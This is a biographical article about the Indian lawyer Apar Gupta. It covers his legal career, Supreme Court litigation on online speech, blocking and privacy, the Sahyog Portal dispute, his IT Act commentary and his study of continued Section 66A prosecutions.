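# Apar Gupta: Indian technology lawyer and co-founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation

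## Legal education and law firm practice, 2002 to 2015

Apar Gupta is a Delhi advocate who writes on technology and democracy and leads the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), an Indian digital rights organisation, as its Founder Director. Gupta has worked on Supreme Court cases about online speech and privacy, wrote a commentary for lawyers on India's main internet statute, and co-founded IFF in 2016. Gupta's career began in commercial litigation and has since involved many of the disputes over how far the Indian state may control what people say and do online.

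### The law behind the work

The Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act) is India's main statute on electronic records, online offences, website blocking and the liability of online platforms. Section 66A made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to send "offensive" messages online, but the Act did not define "offensive". In 2015 the Supreme Court struck the section down in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, calling it "vague and overbroad", as quoted in The Wire. The government's lawyer had assured the judges that officials would not use the section to curb free speech. The judges were not persuaded, reasoning that the section would remain in force after the government changed.

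Section 69A, which remains in force, lets the central government order the blocking of online content on grounds such as national security and public order. Rules from 2009 keep every such order confidential. In Open's July 2026 interview, *Gen Z rewrote the rules of political campaigning, says IFF's Apar Gupta*, Gupta said that the person whose post or account disappears rarely gets a hearing first and that the public almost never sees the order. Outsiders can count the orders mainly through the government's answers in parliament. By Gupta's reading of those answers, the number of web addresses under blocking directions rose from 471 in 2014 to 6,775 in 2022.

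Section 79, the "safe harbour", protects a company from liability for what other people post on its service, so long as it meets certain conditions. Under one of these, Section 79(3)(b), the company must take down unlawful material once the government notifies it. A company that ignores the notice loses its protection and can be held liable for the post. In *Shreya Singhal*, the Supreme Court read this condition narrowly, so that only a court order, or a government notification that fits the constitutional limits on speech, would trigger it.

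Officials now use the same condition to send takedown notices in bulk through the Sahyog Portal, a Ministry of Home Affairs system. Gupta told Open that a July 2026 notice gave the code-hosting site GitHub three hours to remove three repositories of BitChat, a messaging app that works over Bluetooth when the network is down. He argues that such notices amount to a second blocking power without the safeguards of Section 69A, and that the 2015 judgment rules this out. The government acts on the opposite reading. X Corp., which runs the social network X, took the dispute to court. According to SabrangIndia's summary of its filings, agencies ordered the removal of 1,400 posts or accounts between March 2024 and June 2025, and more than 70% of the orders came through the portal.

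Article 19(1)(a) of the Indian Constitution guarantees freedom of speech and expression. Article 19(2) allows "reasonable restrictions" on that freedom, but only for listed purposes, including public order, the security of the state and defamation. A challenge to a speech law therefore tends to depend on whether the law falls within those purposes, and Section 66A did not. Article 21 protects life and personal liberty. It has also covered a right to privacy since a Supreme Court ruling of 24 August 2017, which *The Young Lawyers Behind India's Right To Privacy Fight* (Chaudhuri, 2017) reported the same day.

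Most lawyers in Indian courts are ordinary advocates, but a court can give some of them the rank of senior advocate. *Amit Sibal (India)*, a profile published by the London barristers' chambers 3VB, equates this rank with King's Counsel in England. Sibal received it in 2014, after twelve years of practice in India. Senior advocates argue cases prepared by other advocates, who deal with the client, frame the case, draft the papers and brief the senior.

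Profiles tend to list the landmark cases in which Gupta "appeared". In SCC Online's interview *Technology and Civil Liberties*, Gupta described being a much more junior member of the team in most of these cases, helping to conceive the case and draft pleadings or written submissions while senior advocates argued it.

### Amity Law School

Gupta entered Amity Law School in Delhi in 2002. The school describes itself as the first in the city to start a five-year integrated law degree, which students enter straight from school. Gupta, a first-generation lawyer, said on *Apar Gupta Fights the Good Fight*, an episode of the podcast The Seen and the Unseen, that their parents wanted them to enter a profession rather than business. BW Legal World's November 2020 interview, *In Conversation with Apar Gupta, Co-Founder and Executive Director, Internet Freedom Foundation*, gives the fullest account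 of Gupta's student years. Gupta said there that law looked like a "safe" choice that suited an interest in the social sciences.

Gupta put much early effort into moot courts, mock hearings in which law students argue an invented case before judges. Gupta recalls winning a place on a team within the first month and then not winning another for eight months, over nine selection rounds, often against older students. Ashoka, an organisation that supports social entrepreneurs, gives a different account in *Apar Gupta* (2019), a profile written when it elected Gupta to a fellowship. In the profile, Gupta wins regularly and is judging and mentoring others within a few months. Gupta's own, less flattering account is probably more reliable.

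The college did not allow a student body. Gupta and two batchmates started a student-run blog called "Mutiny in Amity", and Gupta says they were "illegally confined" for it. The allegation is Gupta's own, made thirteen years after graduation to BW Legal World, which had just put Gupta on its "40 Under 40" list. Ashoka mentions campaigns for better facilities and more transparency, but not the blog or the confinement. Gupta also told the magazine about signature drives for better classrooms and for standards in discretionary marking, and about advising students who came before disciplinary committees on natural justice, the principle that a body must give people a fair hearing before it punishes them. Gupta later made much the same complaint about secret blocking orders.

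In the final year of law school, Gupta began a book on the IT Act with a Rhodes Scholarship in mind, a highly competitive award that pays for study at Oxford. Gupta reached the interview but did not get the scholarship, and recalls hearing there that the choice of law school had hurt the application. Amity was new, and the specialised public institutions known as National Law Schools were still opening across the country.

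In August 2017, the Indian Express profiled Gupta and three other lawyers working on the privacy case in *Rhodes scholar to Carnatic singer, meet 4 young lawyers in privacy fight* (Chishti, 2017). The Rhodes scholar in the headline is Gautam Bhatia, not Gupta. Bar and Bench's *Lawyer Gautam Bhatia makes it to 2018 Forbes India 30 Under 30* confirms Bhatia's time at Oxford. The singer is Prasanna S, a software engineer turned lawyer.

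### Karanjawala and Columbia

Gupta graduated in 2007 and joined Karanjawala & Co., a Delhi litigation firm, according to Bar and Bench, a legal news site for which Gupta also wrote a column. Gupta enjoyed the court work there, and they have described learning that strategy and procedure often decide who wins as much as the substance of the law does. They have also acknowledged that they were driven at the time by a desire for status among other lawyers. That ambition would have led to the rank of senior advocate, and the special gown that comes with it also appealed to them.

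After about a year, Gupta left to study for a master's in law at Columbia University in New York. Bar and Bench does not give the year of the degree, but its sequence of jobs suggests roughly 2008 to 2009. Gupta told SCC Online that they went to specialise, as most people do, and took courses on electronic commerce law, intellectual property and international arbitration. In the second semester they turned to seminars on legal scholarship and multiculturalism.

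Gupta said the degree was beneficial, but they could not say that it had directly changed the course of their career. They said it had helped in "small, imperceptible ways", mainly through classmates who practised law in other countries. Gupta's career fits this account fairly well. Arbitration filled much of the next few years, but their interest in technology law dated from before law school, and the book on the IT Act was under way before they went to New York.

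### Accendo and Advani

Back in Delhi, Gupta spent another six months at Karanjawala and then founded a disputes firm, Accendo Law Partners, with Shashank Garg and Animesh Sinha. Advani & Co., a Mumbai firm, soon took over Accendo and made all three founders partners.

This merger took place at the start of June 2011, about four years after Gupta left law school. Bar and Bench's *Indian firm Advani & Co allies with NY firm Moses & Singer* (2011), dated 8 June 2011, describes the merger as less than a week old and names the three founders. Legally India, another legal news site, also gives 2011. Some other accounts give 2010, and Bar and Bench itself gave 2012 when it reported Gupta's resignation in 2015. Gupta remembers the sale as coming within a year of Accendo's founding, which would put the founding in mid-2010 or later, a few months after Bar and Bench's sequence would suggest.

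Legally India reported that Advani had opened a Delhi office that February and brought in the three Accendo partners to make it fully operational. The Global Legal Post's *Indian law firms in merger* describes Advani as an arbitration and commercial firm and names BP and Colgate-Palmolive among its clients. Gupta and the other two partners did work that had little to do with civil liberties. They handled large commercial disputes and arbitrations, in which a private tribunal decides the dispute instead of a court.

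Management was the new part of the job for Gupta. The Delhi team grew to about 12, and the work included recruiting, keeping junior colleagues motivated, looking after clients and ensuring revenue grew at the rate the firm wanted. Gupta told SCC Online that many lawyers do not appreciate how much of a partner's work is management. Reporting by Bar and Bench supports Gupta's account of having managed the office. When Garg, who had left for another firm, returned to Advani to take charge of Delhi, Bar and Bench reported that Garg was replacing Gupta.

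Alongside the arbitrations, Gupta built a practice in technology law. They have said that the Internet and Mobile Association of India, the trade body for the country's online businesses, retained them as counsel. Ashoka lists government departments, start-ups and large technology companies among their clients. Gupta later became a critic of both the state and the platforms. They also taught seminar courses at the National Law Universities in Delhi and Bangalore. During this period they took on their first public interest litigation, a constitutional case that someone files for the public and not only for themselves, representing a cartoonist in a challenge to Section 66A.

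In February 2014, Forbes India published its first "30 Under 30" list. Khaitan (2014) explained in *The Forbes India 30 Under 30 List* that it gave credit for social value as well as profit. Gupta, then 29 and a partner at Advani, appeared under law, policy and politics, as did Pranesh Prakash, policy director of the Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation. Gupta told Bar and Bench that litigators wait so long for a stable practice that any outside recognition is encouraging. Asked whether their fees would go up, Gupta laughed and said that colleagues had often criticised them for billing too little.

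### Independent practice and the senior's gown

Gupta resigned from Advani in March 2015 to practise alone. They told Bar and Bench that month that they had lost interest in managing a firm and wanted to spend more time arguing cases in court. They expected their first work to come from existing clients and hoped to get later work from other lawyers. They ruled out another law firm but could imagine sharing chambers with colleagues whose skills complemented their own. They told Legally India that they wanted media and technology companies as clients, as well as general civil and commercial litigation. Hiroo Advani, the managing partner, said the firm looked forward to sending them cases.

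None of this suggests that Gupta was giving up on the bar. An advocate whom other lawyers hire to argue is already doing the kind of work a senior advocate does, and such a practice was the usual route to becoming one. Two years later, Gupta described a less usual position, telling Chishti that they worked in the space between Harish Salve, whom they called a "rockstar litigant", and Prashant Bhushan, who is known for public interest cases.

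In a 2020 interview with BW Legal World, Gupta said that more clients and more prestigious assignments no longer made them keener on the work. Some early victories in court and in social movements had followed setbacks, and Gupta had gradually come to think that litigation worked best as part of a wider effort that included public campaigning and pressure on regulators and parliament. Gupta remembers no single moment of decision. The change at first made them anxious and confused, because the work that interested them was moving away from legal practice.

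Gupta was already running IFF when they gave this account, and hindsight may have simplified it. In the 2015 interviews, Gupta expressed no doubts about what courts can achieve and wanted to spend more time in them. The two accounts are consistent if the doubts came after the move, which is roughly when Gupta says they began. As a young lawyer at Karanjawala, Gupta had wanted to stand out among other lawyers. In 2020 they said their role was no longer to be the best at everything, but to find talented people and give them room to work.

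## Court cases on speech, privacy and internet access

Gupta's best-known case began while they were a partner at Advani. In March 2015 Gupta told The Hindu that they had commented on the IT Act from its early days, and that a journalist friend was writing about internet censorship. In early 2012 Gupta and the friend took the idea of challenging Section 66A to the People's Union for Civil Liberties (PUCL), an Indian human rights organisation.

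### The challenge to Section 66A

According to Ashoka's profile, Gupta had already challenged Section 66A once, in the public interest case for an unnamed cartoonist. Aseem Trivedi, a cartoonist whom the police had charged under that section, later joined the Supreme Court litigation as a petitioner. But the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) identified Trivedi's lawyer as Vijay Hiremath, so Gupta's client may have been someone else.

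The litigation is named after Shreya Singhal, a law student who petitioned the Supreme Court in November 2012. Earlier that month, police in Maharashtra had arrested two young women over a Facebook post that questioned the shutdown of Mumbai after the politician Bal Thackeray died.

PUCL followed with its own petition in 2013. Karuna Nundy, one of its lawyers, explained the petition in *A Summary of the PUCL PIL filed in the Supreme Court* (Nundy, 2014). Police could arrest people under Section 66A without a warrant, so anyone annoyed by a message only had to persuade an officer to arrest the sender. Nundy gave the example of a professor and an elderly friend who were facing trial for emailing their neighbours a cartoon about West Bengal's chief minister. The man who complained to the police had never received the email. The government had responded to such cases by requiring police to get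 a senior officer's approval before proceeding.

The petition went well beyond Section 66A. It also attacked the secret procedure for blocking websites and the 2011 rules on takedowns, which told platforms to remove material that was "grossly harmful" or "blasphemous" without defining either term. SFLC.in's *PUCL v. Union of India*, a case summary by a digital rights group whose founder represented another petitioner, sets out what PUCL wanted:

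- The Court should suspend Section 66A and end all cases under it. Failing that, a committee of legal and technical experts should review every complaint.
- The government should give written reasons for each blocking order and publish the order in the official gazette, on the blocked page and on a ministry website.
- Platforms should tell users about complaints against their posts. They could remove a post if the user did not reply, if the police registered a case or if a court ordered it.

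Nundy compared blocking websites to banning books. Indian law requires a government that bans a book to publish its order and reasons, and the petition sought the same requirement for blocked websites. On 22 November 2013, two judges called on the government to respond.

Frontline counted ten petitioners in the combined case, including a member of parliament, the writer Taslima Nasrin, the reviews site Mouthshut.com and an industrialist from Pune who died during the hearings. The Hindu described the lawyers as a loose coalition who filed separately but helped one another with research and publicity. Newslaundry's *Internet Inqalab* listed PUCL's three lawyers as Sanjay Parikh, Nundy and Gupta.

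The Supreme Court of India's *Shreya Singhal v. Union Of India* (2015) lists Soli Sorabjee, Shyam Divan and others among the senior advocates, and Parikh, Nundy and Gupta among the remaining lawyers. This fits Gupta's modest description of their own role. Gupta helped to start PUCL's case and probably to draft it, since they described their usual work that way to SCC Online. Nine other petitioners made similar arguments, some through far more senior lawyers, and the Court might well have struck down Section 66A without PUCL.

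### What the Court held in 2015

In their judgment of 24 March 2015, Justices J. Chelameswar and R.F. Nariman distinguished between discussing an idea, advocating it and inciting people to act on it. They held that the state may step in only at incitement, however unpopular the discussion or advocacy. Section 66A covered all three. The judges also found terms such as "annoyance" and "inconvenience" so vague that neither users nor police officers could tell what counted as an offence. They concluded that no part of the section could be saved.

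The Court rejected PUCL's challenge to website blocking and upheld Section 69A and its 2009 rules. It reasoned that the grounds for blocking were narrow, a committee examined each request, and officials had to record written reasons that an affected person could challenge in court. The judges also read the rules as requiring a hearing for the author of a post if officials could identify that person. However, they left the confidentiality rule in place, which makes it hard for people who never see an order to challenge its reasons.

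The Court read Section 79's takedown condition narrowly because it thought companies such as Google could not feasibly judge millions of private complaints. Offended individuals could no longer threaten a platform into deleting a post, but the government could still seek removal by notifying the platform. The wording on government notifications later gave rise to the dispute over the Sahyog Portal.

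Chinmayi Arun, then research director of the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University, Delhi, told The Hindu that the Court had put too much faith in the government's blocking and takedown process. Gupta agreed that India needed better checks, but thought that preventing abuse was properly a job for the legislature and the executive. Gupta was "hopeful" that such a conversation would take place in the near future, but Arun's warning has held up better.

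A study that Gupta co-wrote documented that police kept using Section 66A after the Supreme Court struck it down. PUCL returned to the Court, with legal help from IFF, to ask for directions to stop the prosecutions. *Peoples Union for Civil Liberties v. Union of India* (2022), an order of 12 October, lists Gupta among PUCL's lawyers under Parikh, by then a senior advocate. Seven years after striking down the section, the Court told police to remove it from pending cases and to stop registering new cases under it.

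### Defeats on defamation and internet shutdowns

The next two cases went badly. In *Subramanian Swamy v. Union of India*, politicians, journalists and others asked the Supreme Court to strike down criminal defamation, which carried up to two years in prison. They argued that civil suits for damages were enough to protect reputations, and that the threat of prison deterred people from criticising the powerful. SCC Online lists the case among Gupta's appearances, and his part seems to have been in a separate petition of July 2015 that involved more than ten journalists and raised wider questions than Swamy's.

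In May 2016 the Court upheld the offence of criminal defamation. It treated reputation as part of the right to life under Article 21, which the state could therefore protect with criminal law even if doing so somewhat restricted speech. The petitioners had hoped to build on *Shreya Singhal*, but defamation, unlike annoyance, is one of the grounds on which Article 19(2) allows the state to restrict speech. The criminal code that replaced the old one in 2024 kept the offence.

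*Gaurav Sureshbhai Vyas v. State of Gujarat* challenged Gujarat's shutdown of mobile data in August 2015, during protests by the Patidar community, which wanted reserved places in colleges and government jobs. Officials used Section 144 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, an old power to issue urgent orders against disorder. Vyas, a law student, argued that parliament had already created a specific power over online content in Section 69A, and that officials could not avoid its safeguards by using a general power.

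The Gujarat High Court disagreed, holding that Section 69A dealt with blocking particular websites, while Section 144 could reach the companies that supplied internet access. In February 2016 the Supreme Court refused to interfere. Bar and Bench includes its report of that decision on its page of stories connected with Gupta, which suggests he was involved at the Supreme Court stage but is weak evidence that he played a leading part. The ruling gave district officials judicial backing for internet shutdowns, which soon became common. According to Ashoka's profile, Jammu and Kashmir alone had 58 shutdowns during part of 2019.

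The longest of these cases began in August 2019, when the central government ended the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir and cut off its communications. Anuradha Bhasin, the executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, told the Supreme Court that the newspaper could not publish normally. In January 2020 the Court held in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* that the Constitution protects speech and trade over the internet. It required governments to publish shutdown orders, show that each was proportionate and review them regularly, and barred them from suspending the internet indefinitely. However, the Court did not restore the connection and instead told officials to review their own orders.

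When service returned, it was slow 2G. The Foundation for Media Professionals, a journalists' body, then asked the Court to order 4G, arguing that doctors, students and businesses needed usable speeds during the pandemic. In May 2020 the Court declined and referred the matter to a committee of senior officials led by the Home Ministry's top civil servant, which left the decision with the part of the state responsible for the restrictions. The government restored 4G in February 2021, after about eighteen months without it.

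Some lists of Gupta's cases include *Anuradha Bhasin*, but they rely on a news report about an April 2020 hearing in the 4G case, so his link to the 4G case is better supported. The two cases set out rules that later challengers could cite, but they brought people in Kashmir very little immediate relief.

### Privacy, Aadhaar and the surveillance figures

Gupta had more success in the privacy litigation, again as one lawyer among many. It began in 2012, when K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged Aadhaar, the national identity number that the government links to a person's fingerprints and iris scans. The government replied that the Constitution contained no fundamental right to privacy, citing two old Supreme Court decisions. Because those decisions came from large benches, the Court needed nine judges to reconsider them.

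All nine judges ruled in August 2017 that the right to privacy exists. Any intrusion would need a basis in law, a legitimate aim and means proportionate to that aim. Ashoka describes Gupta as counsel in this case and in the challenge to Aadhaar that followed. Senior advocates, including Shyam Divan and Gopal Subramanium, led the arguments.

The Aadhaar ruling of September 2018 was mostly a defeat for the challengers. The Court ruled by four to one that the scheme passed the new privacy test, so the government could keep requiring the number for welfare benefits and tax returns. But the Court stopped private companies from demanding Aadhaar under the Act and ended compulsory linking to bank accounts and mobile numbers.

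Gupta then went to court as a petitioner. At the end of 2018, Gupta had used India's right to information law to ask the Home Ministry how many electronic surveillance orders it had issued. The requests did not seek the names of anyone under surveillance. The ministry refused on security grounds and later said it regularly destroyed such records. If so, even the state may be unable to determine how often it has used this power.

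Bar and Bench reported on Gupta's challenge in the Delhi High Court from November 2021 to July 2022, when the court was asking the government for its response. By then, Gupta had spent more than three years seeking a figure for the amount of surveillance. The case is connected in practice to the privacy ruling, because a court can hardly judge whether surveillance is proportionate without knowing how much of it there is.

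### The return to practice and the Sahyog case

Gupta stepped down as IFF's executive director in November 2023 and returned to independent practice. They told SCC Online that they had started appearing in court again "towards the beginning of this year", which was 2024 based on the order of their jobs. They have continued their court work since returning to IFF as Founder Director in November 2024. An order by the Supreme Court of India (2025) lists them beside Prashant Bhushan. Eight years earlier, Gupta had placed their own practice between Bhushan's and another lawyer's.

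The largest of the new cases is *X Corp. v. Union of India*, about the Sahyog Portal. X sued in the Karnataka High Court in March 2025, according to JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025). The copy of the judgment on Indian Kanoon, a free database of Indian court rulings, lists Gupta and the senior advocate Aditya Sondhi as counsel for two applicants who wanted to intervene, rather than for X: DigiPub, an association of digital news publishers, and the journalist Abhinandan Sekhri. Publishers had their own reason to take part, since X could speak for its business but the work removed under the notices belonged to other people.

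Gupta and X share the same central argument, which is based on the structure of the IT Act. Section 79(3)(b) sets a condition for keeping the safe harbour and does not grant a power to give orders. Parliament created that power in Section 69A, with a closed list of grounds and a procedure. The Supreme Court upheld Section 69A in 2015, partly because of the procedure. If any authorised official could get the same result by sending a notice under Section 79(3)(b), the government would have little reason to use Section 69A and its safeguards.

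The government argues that the two sections do different things. An order under Section 69A compels a company to block content, and disobeying it is a crime, but a company that receives a notice under Section 79(3)(b) may keep the post up and defend it in court without its immunity. On this view, Sahyog only speeds up delivery of notices the law already allows.

This answer is a reasonable reading of the text, but it has a practical weakness. A large platform gains almost nothing by defending one user's post and risks prosecution if it loses, so it will usually comply. Singh (2026) reported in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* that platforms were increasingly restricting posts by journalists, activists and political parties after such notices, with little transparency or legal recourse.

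Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed X's petition in September 2025. James (2026), in *Karnataka High Court Refuses To Issue Notice On DIGIPUB News Foundation's Plea*, summarises the judge as holding that Section 79(3)(b) is a standalone provision that authorises officials to issue blocking orders, which went further than the government needed. The judge did not apply *Shreya Singhal*, on the ground that it concerned the 2011 rules, which the government had since replaced. This is the most doubtful step in the ruling, because the Supreme Court in *Shreya Singhal* (2015) interpreted Section 79(3)(b) as well as the rules, and the section has not changed.

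According to thetechtrace's *Edition 34*, the judge also dismissed an application to intervene from DigiPub, which Gupta represented, and DigiPub appealed. On 26 March 2026, two judges of the same court declined for the time being to ask the government to respond, and listed the appeal with X's. The Quint's *Karnataka High Court declines to issue notice on Digipub plea* (2026) reported DigiPub's argument that the single judge had heard its application on the merits.

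Meanwhile, the government had tightened the process a little. Since November 2025, only officials above a certain rank may send the notices, and they must state the legal basis and identify the content. A more senior official reviews the notices every month. These changes address some of the complaints about junior police officers, but the reviewer still works for the government and the author still has no right to a hearing.

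The government then asked the Supreme Court to take over the Karnataka appeals and two Bombay High Court petitions by the comedian Kunal Kamra and the senior advocate Haresh Jagtiani, arguing that all four raised identical questions. The court's record of the 22 July hearing, *Union of India v. Digipub News India Foundation* (2026), shows that the government had also applied for a stay. The judges granted it, and Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* reported that they set 10 August as the date for replies.

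The stay stopped the court cases but left the portal running. In September the Bombay High Court adjourned its two petitions without setting a new date (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*). The government can therefore keep using Nagaprasanna's ruling while the challenges wait. X has continued to resist elsewhere, and LiveLaw reported in August that the company had asked the Gujarat High Court to change a direction to join Sahyog (*X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*, 2026).

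### Blocked accounts, gag orders and court records

Individual users' cases have gone somewhat better than the general challenge. In April 2026 Gupta was counsel for a political satirist whose X account the government had ordered blocked. The Delhi High Court restored that account and one other, but allowed the disputed posts to stay blocked for the time being. The order was a partial win because it treated the posts separately from the right to keep an account, so a dispute over some posts need not block everything else a person publishes.

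Other courts have given similar relief. On 19 November 2026, the Karnataka High Court ordered the immediate restoration of a restaurant owner's Instagram account, which had allegedly been blocked on police instructions, according to LiveLaw's *Karnataka High Court Directs Restoration Of Restaurant's Instagram Account* (2026). Gupta has no known connection with that case. The order suggests that judges will examine a particular block even while the challenge to the wider system is on hold, at least for people who can afford to sue.

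Private companies can also use defamation suits to get reporting removed. In September 2025, in a suit by Adani Enterprises, a Delhi court ordered several journalists to take down allegedly defamatory material and stop publishing more, without hearing them first. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting then relied on the order to demand removals from news outlets and platforms, including some that were not parties to the suit.

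Gupta represented one of the journalists, Paranjoy Guha Thakurta. Later that month another judge held that Guha Thakurta did not have to follow the gag order until the court decided otherwise. The ruling did not settle whether the articles were defamatory. Gupta has also represented the financial journalist Sucheta Dalal, who challenged in court a ban on reporting about the Sterling Biotech fraud case.

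Gupta represents the legal database Indian Kanoon in a Supreme Court appeal over the removal of a judgment. After being acquitted of a sexual offence, Karthick Theodore found that the judgment still came up in searches under their name, and in February 2024 the Madras High Court ordered Indian Kanoon to take it down. The appeal concerns whether the privacy right Gupta helped argue for in 2017 includes a right to be forgotten, and whether that right can outweigh the public's interest in open court records.

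One possible compromise is to hide the name and keep the judgment online. That would give Theodore most of what he wants, but a database that had to hide names on request would need a way to decide thousands of claims. The Supreme Court suspended the Madras order in July 2024. In February 2026 it agreed to examine a related question, whether people discharged from a criminal case can have old news reports deleted.

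## The Information Technology Act commentary and public writing

In the Sahyog case, Gupta argues that officials have claimed a power that Parliament never put in the IT Act. In 2011, Gupta made the same kind of argument about other rules under the Act, in the second edition of a book for lawyers that they had begun as a student.

### The commentary and its editions

A practitioner's commentary prints a statute section by section, and after each one the author explains what the words mean, how courts have applied them and what rules the government has made. A lawyer whose client faces a claim over unauthorised access to a computer can turn to Section 43 of the IT Act, find the main judgments together and cite them in court. A judge can use the same pages to check what the lawyers have said. A commentary does not bind a court, but a judge may give some weight to the author's reading if there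 is no decided case on the point.

The IT Act created a need for such books because the subject was new. The Judicial Academy's *Book Review* of another work on the Act points out that older judges and advocates could not have studied the subject at law college, though they now need to know it.

Gupta published the first edition of *Commentary on Information Technology Act, 2000* in 2007, the year they graduated. The library record lists the publisher as Wadhwa and Company of New Delhi and the length as 696 pages. This edition came too early to cover Section 66A, which Parliament added through the 2008 amendment. The second edition, *Commentary on Information Technology Act* (2011), ran to 822 pages and appeared under the LexisNexis Butterworths Wadhwa imprint.

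Tax Heal's sales page, *Book on Information Technology Act with Commentary, Rules, Orders* (2016), dates the third edition of Gupta's commentary to 24 December 2015 and gives its length as 1,044 pages. A bookseller's listing for Gupta (2016), *Commentary on Information Technology Act*, gives the year as 2016. The Supreme Court had already struck down Section 66A by then, so the third edition discusses the judgment, which came in a case Gupta had helped to bring. It also covers the 2013 rules on protecting critical computer systems and reprints policy papers and parliamentary committee reports. The sales page recommends the book to lawyers, internet providers, tribunal members and judicial academies.

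Nikhil Narendran, a technology lawyer at Trilegal, reviewed the second edition for Bar and Bench in August 2011. He found it clear enough for students and useful to practitioners, and praised the diagrams that explain how electronic signatures work. He also liked that Gupta cited most cases through links to the free site Indian Kanoon as well as the subscription databases that lawyers usually cite.

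Gupta's 2011 argument about official powers concerned Section 43A, which deals with companies that handle sensitive personal data. As Narendran summarised it, Gupta questioned whether the government could lay down principles for collecting data when the Act only provided for it to prescribe reasonable security practices. His objection was legal and did not depend on the merits of the principles, which many Indians would have welcomed because the country had no general data protection law at the time.

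Narendran's main complaint was that Gupta did not explain the new rules clause by clause, including those on takedowns and cyber cafes. He acknowledged that the government had finalised the rules only that April, which left Gupta little time. He also noted that Gupta relied on American judgments to discuss when the Act applies to people outside India, and missed a relevant Indian one, *Banyan Tree*. Even so, he thought every IT lawyer should own the book.

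The third edition appears to be the latest, and the government has replaced the 2011 takedown rules since it came out. A lawyer working on the Sahyog dispute could still use the book for the history of the safe harbour, but would need another source for the current rules. LexisNexis also sells a competing section-by-section commentary, Duggal (2023), *Cyber Law*, which is more than seven years newer.

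Gupta told SCC Online that they were revising the book. The interview is undated, but SCC Online lists it between *In Conversation with Malak Bhatt* (8 October 2024) and *In Conversation with Nitin Potdar* (11 November 2024), so Gupta was working on the revision towards the end of their year away from IFF.

An author note on The Quint calls the commentary "authoritative". Writers often supply such notes themselves, so the description is weak evidence of the commentary's standing. A large legal publisher also paid for two further editions, which is stronger evidence.

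### The study of Section 66A prosecutions

Gupta's most influential piece of research is *Section 66A and other legal zombies*, a working paper published through IFF in late 2018. Gupta wrote it with Abhinav Sekhri, another advocate (not the journalist Abhinandan Sekhri from the Sahyog case). Sekhri and Gupta (2018) asked whether police and courts had stopped using Section 66A after the Supreme Court struck it down.

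The prosecutions should have stopped at once. An unconstitutional offence is void from the start unless the Court says otherwise, which it had not done here. Pending prosecutions therefore fall away, convictions lapse, and anyone in custody only for that offence can go free.

Sekhri and Gupta began with press reports. In one case from 2017, police arrested a 22-year-old over a doctored picture of Uttar Pradesh's chief minister. In another, an 18-year-old spent 42 days in jail for a Facebook post about a court ruling that the Ganges was a living entity. He had asked whether someone would face criminal charges if a person drowned in it. In both cases the police later changed the charge from Section 66A to Section 66, which made little sense for a Facebook post because it deals with hacking and similar damage.

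Gupta and Sekhri (2018) then searched two legal databases and found 45 cases on Indian Kanoon from 2018 alone and 21 on SCC Online since March 2015. They also published the list so that others could check it. Some of the cases dated from before the judgment, but police had opened others after it. One man in Madhya Pradesh had been in jail since 7 August 2018 in a 2018 case that combined Section 66A with charges of stirring up religious hostility. Some judges granted or refused bail without noticing that one of the offences no longer existed. In the Kerala High Court, the same judge cited *Shreya Singhal* in some Section 66A cases and did not mention it in others.

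These numbers cannot show how common the problem was, as the authors acknowledged. The databases mostly hold High Court decisions, cover only some district courts and contain no police records, so they miss people whose cases never reached those courts. The searches did establish that the prosecutions were real and occurred in large cities such as Mumbai as well as in remote places.

The third source, national crime statistics, was weaker. The National Crime Records Bureau had reported many arrests under Section 66A, then said that an error had inflated the figures and that it would stop publishing them. Sekhri and Gupta argued that the faulty figures still supported their conclusion, but the figures add little, and the paper would have been stronger without that claim. The stronger point is that the government had given up the one national count that might have settled the question.

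The paper considered three explanations for the prosecutions: officials were defying the Court, they thought the ruling did not require them to act, or they did not know about it. It argued that any of the three showed a "signal failure" across institutions. It concentrated on the third and found that India had no system for telling police stations that the Supreme Court had struck down an offence. The official online copy of the IT Act still included Section 66A. The government's gazette announces new laws but has no section for judgments. The Delhi High Court's rules did not provide for passing Supreme Court decisions down to trial judges.

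The lack of communication channels was only part of the problem. While the Section 66A case was pending, the government had written to every state's chief secretary and police chief, urging restraint in using the offence. Sekhri and Gupta could find no similar letter announcing that the offence had been struck down.

An older case shows how much harm this can do. In the early 1980s the Supreme Court struck down Section 303 of the Indian Penal Code, which imposed a mandatory death sentence on prisoners who committed murder while serving life. In 2012 a Rajasthan court sentenced a man to death under it anyway. The High Court, which must review every death sentence, caught the mistake. Most people charged under Section 66A could expect no such automatic review, so they needed a lawyer who knew the law and raised the point.

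As a quick remedy, the authors suggested that the Supreme Court order officials to enforce its ruling. They preferred a permanent fix, in which the government would either automatically introduce an amendment in Parliament whenever the Court struck down a provision or publish constitutional judgments in the gazette.

### PUCL's applications and the Zombie Tracker

The first response came within days, when the government added footnotes to its online statutes on 6 November 2018, according to NewsClick's *Dreaded Section 66A of IT Act*. The footnotes said that the Court had struck down Section 66A and Section 303. The working paper had singled out the same two provisions, so coincidence is unlikely. The police continued to use Section 66A after the footnotes appeared, and Zombie Tracker's *66A and other Legal Zombies* (2018), a post by IFF, cited a new case from 14 November.

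IFF took the study to PUCL, which Gupta had represented in *Shreya Singhal*. Zombie Tracker's *Supreme Court issues notice to check any 66A Cases* (2019) reported that PUCL had asked the Supreme Court to have the government notify state officials, to alert the district courts and to order a count of all prosecutions since the judgment. Abrar's *Supreme Court expresses dismay over violations of Section 66A of IT Act* described the judges' reaction in January 2019 and reported that Shreya Singhal was planning a contempt petition. The government replied that two ministries were already spreading the news through their websites, workshops and seminars, according to PUCL (2021).

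The Court ruled on 15 February 2019. Parikh again led PUCL's lawyers, and Zombie Tracker's *Section 66A bites ‘zombie’ dust* (2019) lists Gupta and Sekhri on the team. The Supreme Court of India (2019) accepted a proposal from the Attorney General, the government's chief lawyer. Every High Court would send the judgment to its district courts within eight weeks, and the central government would send it to the states' chief secretaries, who would inform the police. The plan closely followed the quick remedy in the working paper. Internet Freedom Foundation's *To stab or not to stab* credits the research with the result, which is fair because PUCL's application relied on that research.

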